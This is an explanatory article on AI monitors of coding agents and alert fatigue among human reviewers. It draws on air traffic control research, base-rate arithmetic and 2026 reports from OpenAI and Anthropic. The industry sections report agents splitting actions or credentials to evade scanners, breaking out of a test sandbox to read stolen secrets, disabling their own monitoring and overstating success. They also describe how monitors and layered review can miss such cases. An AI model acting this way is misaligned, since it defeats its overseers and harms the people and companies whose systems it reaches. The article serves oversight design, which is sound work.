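# Designing Alerts from AI Monitors So That Human Reviewers Keep Responding

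## False alerts, nuisance alerts and the arithmetic of rare events

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that works through a task in many steps. For example, it might edit a piece of software, run the tests, fix what broke and submit the result. Companies run more of these tasks than their staff can read through, so they use a second program, called an AI monitor, to read what the agent does and flag anything suspicious. The monitor, often an AI model itself, escalates a case by sending it to a human reviewer, who decides whether to dismiss the alert, look further or stop the agent. Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity in large organizations was scarce even before agents began to produce code. Unless the monitor can also block the agent, an alert has no effect until a reviewer takes it seriously.

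Air traffic controllers have worked with automated warnings for decades, and most research on how they respond concerns two of those warnings. One, the conflict alert, warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. The software projects the aircraft's positions a short time ahead and raises the alert if any projected distance between them is at or below the required minimum (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*). The US Federal Aviation Administration's standing orders require the controller to then evaluate the reason for the alert without delay and take appropriate action (*Section 13. Automation- En Route*).

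A minimum safe altitude warning means that an aircraft is too low for the terrain or obstacles in its area, rather than too close to other traffic. The version for aircraft between airports covers those already below a set minimum altitude and those that the computer predicts will go below it, according to the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026). Minimum safe altitude warnings, like traffic warnings, leave the controller to choose the remedy.

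### Hits, misses and the threshold

Signal detection theory, which began in research on human perception, sorts the work of any alerting system into four outcomes.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | Hit | Miss |
| Hazard absent | False alert | Correct silence |

Allendoerfer and colleagues count a conflict as present when the aircraft would lose separation if nobody acted. Once a controller has acted, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers have to judge from the radar tracks whether the conflict alert was true.

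An alert usually depends on a score crossing a threshold. Suppose that an AI monitor gives every run (one task, from start to finish) a suspicion score between 0 and 100, and alerts at 80. If its developers lower the threshold to 40, the monitor will catch bad runs that score 50 or 60, but it will also flag every harmless run that scores between 40 and 80. Raising the threshold removes harmless runs from the queue, along with some of the bad ones. Axelsson (1999) describes the two extremes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper on programs that search computer logs for break-ins. A program that flags every event catches every break-in but also flags all the innocent activity, while one that flags nothing has no false alerts and catches no break-ins.

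Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the detection rate on one axis and the false-positive rate on the other. Each threshold is a point on the curve, so changing the threshold only moves the system along it. Reducing both misses and false alerts requires a detector whose scores for bad and harmless cases overlap less, which gives a different curve. Signal detection theorists call this property sensitivity. A monitor might gain sensitivity from a better model or from more information about what the agent did.

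The right point on the curve depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed conflict can end in a collision, while a false alert may make an aircraft descend unnecessarily. Allendoerfer and colleagues attribute the low thresholds of air traffic alerts to this difference. Some of the false alerts controllers hear therefore result from a deliberate choice, and better engineering alone would not have prevented them.

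Designers of predictive alerts also have to choose how far ahead the software looks. Allendoerfer and colleagues add two categories that the fourfold table lacks. A "hit but late" is a true alert that comes too late for anyone to prevent the loss of separation. A "false alert but early" is one that the software would not have raised if it had waited a little longer. For example, two aircraft fly toward the same point from opposite directions, the software raises the alarm, and twelve seconds later one of them makes a turn that its pilot had already planned. A longer look-ahead time gives fewer late hits but more early false alerts. It has to be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, read the altitudes, decide and speak, and then for the pilot to answer and the aircraft to move. The same trade-off applies to an AI monitor that watches a run in progress. Alerting at the first odd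 step will flag agents that were about to do something sensible, but by the time the monitor has proof, the damage may be done.

### Nuisance alerts

A controller sees two aircraft converging and tells one to turn left. The pilot acknowledges and begins to bank. The conflict alert sounds anyway, because the software works from radar positions and does not take in the radio call, so it still projects that the aircraft will meet on their old paths.

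This alert is correct by the system's own rule, and it counts as a hit in the fourfold table because the aircraft would have lost separation had the controller done nothing. But the controller learns nothing from it, and it arrives while they are already fixing the problem. An alert that is correct by the rule but useless to the person who gets it is a nuisance alert. Wickens, Rice and colleagues found in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) that controllers often respond before the conflict alert sounds. *The Complexity of Signal Detection* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) attributes the difficulty to having two detectors, the controller and the software, that watch the same traffic independently. Signal detection theory describes either detector quite well, but it is less useful for describing an alert whose value depends on what the controller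 has already noticed.

Correct alerts can be useless for other reasons. The 2007 study's list includes alerts sent to controllers whose traffic is not affected, alerts that return after the controller has dealt with them, and alerts for aircraft that the controller is keeping apart by a method the software cannot detect, such as having the pilots watch each other. It also includes alerts that are simply too loud. AI monitors could cause similar problems. For example, a monitor with a rule against mass deletion might flag an agent for deleting four thousand files when the user had asked it to delete them.

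Sources define "false alert" and "nuisance alert" differently, which affects how one reads their numbers. Allendoerfer and colleagues count false alarms as one of seven kinds of nuisance alert. They report that in air traffic control, "false alert" refers specifically to an alert between a real aircraft and a phantom produced by a radar error. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, call an alarm a "true false alarm" only if it goes off when the measured value never crossed the threshold, and a nuisance alarm if the value crossed it but no response is needed.

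It is more useful to call an alert false when there is no hazard, and a nuisance when the system followed its rule but the operator gained nothing. An alert can be both. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin give the example of aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways, which fly toward each other for a while on paths designed to keep them apart. The software extends each path in a straight line and alerts, as its rule requires, although no hazard exists.

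False alerts and nuisance alerts need different remedies. A higher threshold or a better detector reduces false alerts, but neither does much to prevent a nuisance alert about an aircraft the controller has already turned. The evidence of convergence was strong and the software interpreted it correctly, but it had no information that someone was dealing with the problem. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin point out that US ground systems give controllers no way to enter that information so that the software can withhold the alert and keep monitoring in the background. A controller can suppress a specific alert, which under the FAA order counts as a statement that appropriate action "has or will be taken", but by then the alert has usually interrupted them.

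### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2001) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when an alert sounds, and reliance is trusting that all is well when no alert sounds. A reviewer complies with the monitor by promptly opening every case it escalates and relies on it by never looking at runs it passed over, and can do either one without the other.

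Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin define compliance as always responding and reliance as complete trust, but operators show both in degrees that change with experience. The best-known change is the cry-wolf effect, a loss of compliance in which earlier false alerts make operators respond to true alerts more slowly or not at all. Experiments disagree about whether false alerts reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

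False alerts are also more visible to reviewers than misses. After a week of handling alerts, a reviewer has a fair idea of how many are false. Misses go unnoticed unless somebody reads a sample of unflagged runs or the harm surfaces elsewhere. Until then, a reviewer can go on assuming for months that unflagged runs are fine, with no evidence either way.

### How often an alert is true

Precision is the share of alerts that are true. It depends on three numbers. The detection rate, h, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate, p, is the share of all cases that are bad. Then

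precision = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The formula is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. The numerator is the share of all cases that are bad and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged, so it covers every alert. Readers can easily confuse f with the "false alert rate" that Wickens and colleagues give for conflict alerts, which is the share of alerts that were false, or one minus precision. A monitor can have a tiny f even when almost all its alerts are false.

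A hypothetical monitor checks 100,000 agent runs a day, of which 10 are seriously bad, a base rate of 0.0001. It catches 90% of the bad runs (h = 0.9) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (f = 0.01). On a typical day it produces the following.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

Nine of the roughly 1,009 alerts are true, a precision of 0.9%. A reviewer who takes them in order will find about one true alert in every 112.

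The monitor is still useful. It narrows the search from 100,000 runs to about a thousand, and a flagged run is about 89 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. But the reviewer does not experience that improvement, because they see a hundred dull cases in a row.

For half the alerts to be true, false alerts would have to fall to nine a day, the same number as true alerts. That means f(1 − p) = hp, which gives an f of about 0.00009, or 9 in 100,000. The monitor would have to flag harmless runs about 110 times less often while keeping the same detection rate. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, because catching all ten bad runs with f still at 1% would only raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%.

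A higher threshold partly solves the problem, but it makes the monitor miss more serious cases. Suppose it cuts the false-positive rate f to 0.1% and the hit rate h to 50%. The reviewer now gets about 105 alerts a day, five of them true, so precision is nearly 5%. The reviewer has 900 fewer false alerts to check each day, but the monitor misses four additional serious cases.

The argument comes from computer security. Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. Even with perfect detection, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only two thirds of the alarms are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are true. At 100 false alarms a day, the share falls to about 2%, and Axelsson believed that nobody would then care when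 the alarm went off. The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but Axelsson acknowledged that the claim about people was a belief. There were no experiments on security staff, so the paper relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. Half is therefore a convenient benchmark, but no one has shown that reviewers start or stop paying attention at that point.

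Security teams still face this problem. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, rank the low base rate among the main causes of alert fatigue. They cite measurements from one large operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Because that figure is a share of alerts, it is a precision, and it is about one-ninetieth of the invented monitor's 0.9%. It comes from a single site, but it suggests that 0.9% is not unrealistically low.

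The invented monitor leaves 98,991 runs unflagged, and only one of them is bad, so a reviewer who assumes that an unflagged run is fine will almost never be wrong. That is little evidence that the monitor works, because bad runs are so rare that a monitor that never flagged anything would also be right about 99.99% of runs.

These numbers depend heavily on which unit the monitor judges and how the hazard is defined. If the monitor scores each action separately and a run contains 50 actions, holding false alerts to 1% of runs requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 5,000 actions, assuming that the errors are independent. Allendoerfer and colleagues report a suggestion from research on collision warnings in cars to define the dangerous event more broadly, as a loss of safe distance instead of a crash, which raises the base rate and therefore precision. Suppose that the invented monitor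 looked for any breach of the agent's instructions, and that 500 runs a day contained one. With h and f unchanged, precision would rise to about 31%. The reviewer would then open about 1,450 cases a day, and many of the 450 true ones would be nuisance alerts because the breaches were too small to need any action.

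## How AI monitors put warnings before people today

AI developers put warnings before people in two main ways. In the first, a monitor reads each run after it ends and queues the suspicious ones for review, usually by a safety or security team. In the second, the agent stops partway through a run and waits for a person to approve its next action. That person is usually whoever gave the agent the task, and they generally want it finished.

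### A queue of flagged runs

OpenAI keeps a queue of flagged runs from the coding agents that its own staff use. These agents can reach some company systems and read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards, and in some cases they could try to alter that code. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor reads the whole conversation, including the commands the agent ran, their results and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). Within 30 minutes of the end of a run, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts the staff who investigate. People see only the runs it flags. The 30 minutes don't include the time a person then takes to open the case.

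By March 2026 the system had been operating for five months and had reviewed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations had triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately provoking the agents to test them. No real conversation had reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behavior such as coherent scheming, where an agent works deceptively toward a goal of its own.

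Over five months, or about 150 days, the reviewers received about seven moderate alerts a day. The rate per run depends on what "tens of millions" means.

| Runs in five months | Runs per day | One moderate alert per |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | about 133,000 | 20,000 runs |
| 50 million | about 333,000 | 50,000 runs |
| 90 million | 600,000 | 90,000 runs |

(OpenAI counts alerts by conversation and the total by run. If some conversations contain several runs, the rate per conversation is higher.)

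The hypothetical monitor in the previous section raised about 1,009 alerts on 100,000 runs. At OpenAI's rate, the same number of runs would produce at most five moderate alerts. Even if all of them were false, the false-positive rate would be at most 0.005%, below the 0.009% at which half of the hypothetical monitor's alerts would be true. A team could also read seven cases a day properly, but IT Brief UK gives no count of alerts below the moderate level, which may also take up reviewers' time.

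None of this shows how precise the alerts are, because the base rate is unknown. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 runs deserved a moderate alert. A monitor that raised only five alerts per 100,000 runs would miss at least half of those 10, however accurate its alerts were. A low alert rate could come from a good monitor reading the work of well-behaved agents, or from a poor monitor that misses most of what agents do wrong.

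OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses bad runs in real traffic. Its best evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, plus others. This suggests that the monitor catches conspicuous cases, but the comparison leaves out any bad run that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed. The monitor also caught every attempt in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI describes that test as easier in several respects than real use. Less than 0.1% of traffic goes unmonitored, which could be as many as 20,000 out of 20 million runs.

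Some of the 1,000 alerts came from deliberate tests. If half did, real work produced only three or four alerts a day. A test alert becomes a nuisance alert once the reviewer works out that a colleague staged it. Test alerts can keep reviewers in practice or teach them to expect a drill, depending on how many there are and how soon reviewers can recognize them.

The figures also don't show how well the reviewers judged the alerts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many true alerts they dismissed. IT Brief UK describes one case that led to action. An agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on a permitted method. At one point it split up what it was building so that no single step looked suspicious. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them, after which similar incidents became rarer but did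 not stop.

The number of alerts depends heavily on what counts as a hazard. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading a monitor, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. Each rate is at least 400 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. The agents, the users and the definition of "severe" all differ, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI's monitor misses hundreds of cases for each one it finds. But at 133,000 runs a day, a 2% rate would mean about 2,700 cases of each kind daily, and no team could read that many as carefully as it could read seven.

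### What the reviewer receives

OpenAI has since put more software between the agent and the reviewer. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers ahead of the human response. The first is a set of activation probes, small detectors that read a model's internal signals instead of its text. The others are, in order, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. More layers can remove false alerts with little effort, but they can also lose true ones. If each layer passes on only what it flags, and flags 95% of the real cases that reach it, about 81% of real cases will reach a person.

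Investigating before sending an alert could also give reviewers context that outside customers currently lack. Companies that build their own agents on OpenAI's models can receive alerts from its monitoring. OpenAI's undated guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes the process. The first message contains only the alert's ID number, which the customer's software uses to fetch the details before searching the company's own records for the work concerned. The details include at most a category of concern, and the field for the reason can be blank. The customer's reviewer therefore has to reconstruct what the agent was doing before judging whether it was wrong, whereas an air traffic controller who gets a conflict alert already has both aircraft on the radar display.

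OpenAI tells these customers that a flag means the agent's actions need review and is not proof of wrongdoing. The monitor can stop some conversations automatically, but it runs alongside the agent, which may complete the action before the monitor stops it. Even an alert that marks the request as paused does not confirm that the agent stopped. The reviewer therefore has to find out whether the action was harmful and whether it is still going on.

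### Live requests for approval

A live request avoids that uncertainty because nothing happens until the person answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before every file write and every shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The type of action alone triggered these requests, without a monitor judging the action suspicious, so a request carried almost no information about danger.

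Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. To avoid this, users could either set up a sandbox or switch the requests off. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do, but users have to configure it for each new capability.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because if 999 of every 1,000 commands were harmless, an attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they evidently read some requests, but people can reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line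 users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission request, and many of those rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring compliance. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

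The cry-wolf effect could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since nearly every earlier request had been harmless. Tiredness could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate the two. Neither explains the low starting point as easily. The testers may have been less careful than they would be outside the study, because deleting a database in the test environment would not have harmed them. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

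Anthropic gave the same commands to its replacement for the requests, a classifier that checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89.0%, and its performance did not decline over a session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would therefore have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. The testers saw every request. People who saw only the few that a classifier had picked out might do better, but the experiment did not test that. The comparison also leaves out how many harmless commands the classifier blocked.

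Anthropic, which sells the product, made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 under the name auto mode. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode returns to manual approval. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked to decide what to do next. Users cannot approve some actions within auto mode, such as sending secrets outside the company. They have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

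Data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

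OpenAI takes a similar approach in Codex, its coding agent, which has an "auto-review" mode where a second model examines actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. For agents that work for hours or days, checking each action separately is not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that split a login credential into two fragments so that a scanner looking for whole credentials would not find it. Each step could have passed as acceptable. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reads the whole run in progress and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alert is false. The company made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and the company judged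 everything they missed to be of low severity.

### From alert to action in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a chronology detailed enough to follow three alerts from the software to the people.

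| Alert | What staff did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: scanning of the internal network | Traced it to the test and advised that stopping was not required | Agents kept their access to an internal software service for another eight days |
| July 5: the service had failed under the agents' activity | Found that agents had gained administrator access, and took the service offline that day | Tests resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet on July 8 |
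| July 19, 12:03 UTC: unusual activity by internal accounts | Began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC | Agents had read 956 stored secrets by then |

These alerts came from conventional security tools. OpenAI had mainly monitored models' reasoning in internal coding work, and the research tests fell largely outside that monitoring. The reassuring figures from March therefore covered different work from that in which the incident began.

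Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June 27 alert among the signs that the company failed to act on. The on-call staff investigated the alert and correctly identified the test behind it. They also learned that the agents were using the software service as an improvised message board and a way into the rest of the network, but they misjudged how serious this was. The test required agents to find and exploit security flaws, so an alert about agents probing a network may have looked like the test working as intended. About a month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent use the message board and had seen agents reach the internet without permission. If the alert had included that history, stopping the test might have seemed the obvious choice. Even in early July, by OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not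 understand what the communication between agents meant.

On July 19, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. The agents read the secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert. They took full control of the underlying machine a little over an hour later. The chronology does not record when somebody first opened the alert, so the time could have gone into noticing it, investigating it or deciding what to do. By July 19, the intrusion at Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not connect its alert with that announcement until July 20.

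OpenAI has changed what happens when reviewers are unsure. Its monitors of model reasoning now notify staff, with a goal of 30 minutes from detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The June test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, but the new rule would require somebody to establish that continuing was safe. If both time limits had applied to the July 19 alert and staff had kept to them, they would have paused the activity by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end tests automatically if the people it pages do not respond.

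OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The estimate covers detection but not how staff would have responded. The June 27 alert reached staff two weeks before the breach, and it made no difference because they let the test continue.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic found the similar incidents it disclosed without an alert, by auditing 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's first incident became public. The alert of July 19 contradicts The Next Web's conclusion that neither company had discovered an agent's breakout through automated detection, although that alert came late and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. Agents have also weakened the systems that monitor them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), so a monitor that sends no alerts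 may have stopped working.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust them too much, override their output and stop them. It does not limit how many alerts a person may receive or specify how quickly they must respond. An amendment postponed the act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company's internal coding agent would not usually count as high-risk.

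## The view that nuisance alerts must be cut first

People who hold this view think reviewers stop responding mainly because most alerts waste their time. Making alerts louder will not help if reviewers have learned that alerts rarely matter, so developers should remove the useless ones first. The best field evidence comes from air traffic control, where the FAA studied several hundred alerts after controllers failed to act on warnings in a series of accidents.

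### Warnings that controllers did not act on

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2006), a letter to the head of the FAA, concerns 11 accidents since December 2002. In ten, an aircraft apparently flew into the ground or an obstacle while its pilots still had control of it. In the eleventh, two aircraft collided in the air. In three of the 11 accidents, air traffic control software gave a timely warning, but no controller intervened.

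The first happened in Guam in 2002, when an Airbus A330 came in too low at night. A minimum safe altitude warning flashed on the approach controller's display for 75 seconds, and a tone sounded for five. The controller heard the tone but called nobody, because she wrongly believed that a second tone would follow if the danger continued. She told investigators that these warnings "go off all the time". The aircraft hit power lines, and a cockpit alarm prompted the crew to climb away with about 30 feet to spare.

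In California in 2004, the pilot of a small aircraft followed an instruction meant for another aircraft with a similar call sign and descended toward mountains. One controller received a warning and decided he did not need to pass it on. Two others said they had not noticed theirs. Both people on board died. In 2006, also in California, a conflict alert stayed on controllers' displays for about 40 seconds before two small aircraft collided, killing three people. The alarm can be heard in the background of a controller's radio call, but all three controllers who should have noticed the alert said they had neither seen nor heard it.

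Investigators thought these controllers had been working conscientiously. When investigators asked what might explain the missed warnings, controllers repeatedly blamed "nuisance alarms". Routine flights near airports set off conflict alerts, and some approaches over high ground set off altitude warnings even when the aircraft was where it should be. The NTSB asked the FAA to redesign both alerts so that they reliably caught controllers' attention. It also warned that making altitude warnings more noticeable would not work unless the FAA dealt with the false ones.

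The controllers' explanation is plausible, but people who have just missed a warning before a fatal crash have a reason to blame the warning system. The Guam controller had also misunderstood how the alarm worked, and reducing nuisance alerts would not have corrected that. In at least two of the 11 accidents, controllers did not miss or mishandle an alert, although Allendoerfer and colleagues write that they did in all 11. Near Santa Barbara, the controller's display showed no warning before an aircraft hit a mountain, because the pilot was flying under visual rules and had not asked for the warning service. Near Denver, the software settings kept the tower's audible alarm off until the aircraft was five miles away. The tower controller then warned the pilot immediately, but the aircraft crashed within seconds.

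### What controllers did in the 2007 study

FAA managers had asked for a study in June 2006. Allendoerfer and colleagues collected records of 36,705 conflict alerts and 11,744 minimum safe altitude warnings, covering about a week at each facility. They could not examine that many in detail, so they selected 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 altitude warnings, mainly from the hours and sectors with the most alerts at each facility. A sector is the block of airspace that one controller or small team handles.

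The researchers then asked for recordings of the controllers' radio and telephone calls. For each alert, they transcribed everything said to or about the aircraft from five minutes before the alert to five minutes after it. They counted any message meant to deal with the danger as a response, from telling a pilot about nearby traffic to ordering a turn. The usable recordings covered 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings. They came from 5 en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, and 15 of the 17 terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports. Recordings from the other two terminal facilities were missing or unusable.

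Controllers responded to 38% of conflict alerts en route and 56% in terminal airspace. They responded to 9% of altitude warnings en route (only four of 46) and 39% in terminal airspace.

Many of the unanswered alerts concerned flights that controllers had already made arrangements for, such as military exercises, training flights and helicopters on agreed routes. Such flights made up 52% of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts and 85% of those in en route altitude warnings. Controllers were right not to respond to these alerts, but they still had to look at each one to find out that it needed no response.

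When controllers did respond, they had usually noticed the problem before the alert. They responded to 394 aircraft in connection with a conflict alert, and for 67% of these the response came before the alert. The figure for altitude warnings was 68%.

Other alerts ended too quickly to be useful. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to recognize an alert, decide what to do and speak to the pilot, and for the aircraft to respond. But 31% of en route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, and 36% of terminal conflict alerts and 53% of terminal altitude warnings lasted 15 seconds or less. Either the controller had already dealt with these situations or they resolved themselves.

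The remaining responses were often slow. In 23 cases, the controller first responded after the conflict alert, with an instruction to change course, height, speed or route. The median delay was 88 seconds. The researchers infer that controllers usually wait to see how a situation develops and do not regard most conflict alerts as urgent.

However, the 88 seconds may partly reflect how the researchers sorted the instructions. They could not tell whether these 23 were responses to the conflict or routine instructions the controller would have given anyway. They separately counted instructions that were clearly about the conflict, for example because the controller mentioned the other aircraft or said "immediately". Only three of those were first responses after the alert, and their median delay was four seconds. The 88 seconds is therefore weak evidence that controllers respond slowly, although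 three cases are too few to show that they respond quickly.

### How many alerts were unnecessary

The study's best-known estimate is that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary. It combines the alerts that received no response with those that came after the controller had already responded. En route, 62% of conflict alerts received no response. Of the other 38%, about 67% came after a response. Then

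unnecessary share = 0.62 + (0.67 × 0.38) ≈ 0.87

For terminal conflict alerts, the same calculation is 0.44 + (0.67 × 0.56), or about 0.81. It has no separate term for short alerts because most of them would already be in one of the two groups.

| Alert and facility | Alerts with recordings | Response | No response | No response, or response before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 231 | 38% | 62% | 87% |
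| Conflict alert, terminal | 376 | 56% | 44% | 81% |
| Altitude warning, en route | 46 | 9% | 91% | 97% |
| Altitude warning, terminal | 132 | 39% | 61% | 87% |

A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) gave only the lower figures, from the "no response" column, as its estimate of unnecessary alerts. By that count, 44% of conflict alerts in terminal airspace were unnecessary. The share is 81% if one also counts alerts about problems that the controller was already handling.

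Many of these are plainly nuisance alerts, but the higher figure is right only if a controller who has spoken to the pilot never has further use for the alert. In most of the early responses, the controller only told a pilot about nearby traffic and did not change anyone's path. If the pilot then fails to see the other aircraft, an alert might usefully prompt the controller to order a turn. Allendoerfer and colleagues themselves suggest that alerts may prompt controllers to check back with a pilot they have already warned.

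The percentages also come from unusually bad hours, because the researchers deliberately looked where alerts were most common. That suits a study of desensitization, which is most likely in those hours, but controllers on a typical shift may see a smaller share of nuisance alerts. Lost recordings distorted the sample further. Southern California's terminal facility produced 504 of the 1,573 conflict alerts but only 20 of the 607 with usable recordings.

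Even by the higher estimate, the controller first responded after the alert in only about 100 of the 607 conflict alerts. Those alerts are the most likely to have given the controller new information, so any attempt to reduce nuisance alerts has to preserve them.

### Removing nuisance alerts without losing warnings

Making the software slower to alert can prevent timely warnings, as an accident in Houston in 2004 showed. To limit nuisance alarms, FAA staff had set the altitude warning to ignore aircraft that routinely flew low on visual approaches. The software could not apply different limits to aircraft approaching on instruments in poor weather. According to the NTSB, a business jet on an instrument approach set off the warning only 11.5 seconds before it struck a light pole. The controller responded promptly but had too little time to warn the crew.

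The NTSB recommended separate limits for the two kinds of approach, which should reduce nuisance alarms in good weather and give earlier warnings in bad weather. Most of the remedies in the 2007 study similarly give the software information it can use to separate useful alerts from useless ones.

Better rules can cut some nuisance alerts. The altitude warning compares each aircraft with a grid of minimum altitudes. In terminal airspace, each square of the grid is two nautical miles across, so a single hill can raise the minimum for the whole square. Allendoerfer and colleagues support smaller squares. They also recorded a pilot asking why the published approach to an airport kept producing low-altitude alerts. The controller replied that somebody had set the grid to the wrong altitudes, and added, "I don't know if or when they'll ever fix it".

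Conflict alerts would improve if the software had more information about what aircraft were about to do. The researchers prefer to take this information from equipment that already has it, such as transmitters that broadcast an aircraft's movements and data links that carry instructions to the cockpit. They reject having controllers type in every instruction they give by radio, because controllers would fall behind in heavy traffic and the software would lack the information when alerts matter most.

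An AI monitor could likewise take the user's instructions from the conversation instead of relying on a reviewer to enter them.

Air traffic control facilities can already switch off alerts in a chosen area, such as a military training zone. The study proposes also suppressing alerts based on the type of aircraft, whether it is on a training flight and which runway it is approaching. The system would never suppress alerts for an aircraft transmitting an emergency code. To find places that need a new rule, staff could search the logs for locations where controllers often suppress alerts by hand, then test whether the rule reduces nuisance alerts there.

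Suppression can be partial. For example, the software could withhold the alert for two aircraft approaching parallel runways when it projects that they will come too close in 75 seconds, but issue it if the projected time falls to 25 seconds. The main drawback is complexity, because traffic patterns change with the time of day and the season, so a facility might need many zones. A supervisor who activated the wrong one could silence alerts that controllers needed.

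Controllers can suppress a single alert by hand, but they have little reason to. Many alerts end before the controller could finish the entry, and a suppressed alert may not come back if the situation gets worse. Controllers also fear being blamed if an accident follows.

Allendoerfer and colleagues propose that suppression should end automatically when the situation lasts too long or becomes more urgent. In their examples, the alert returns if the aircraft are still in conflict 20 seconds later, or if the projected time until they come too close falls from 75 seconds to 45. Because the alert can return, the controller can dismiss it without having to predict everything correctly. A controller could not suppress an alert that already met the stricter 45-second threshold when it first sounded.

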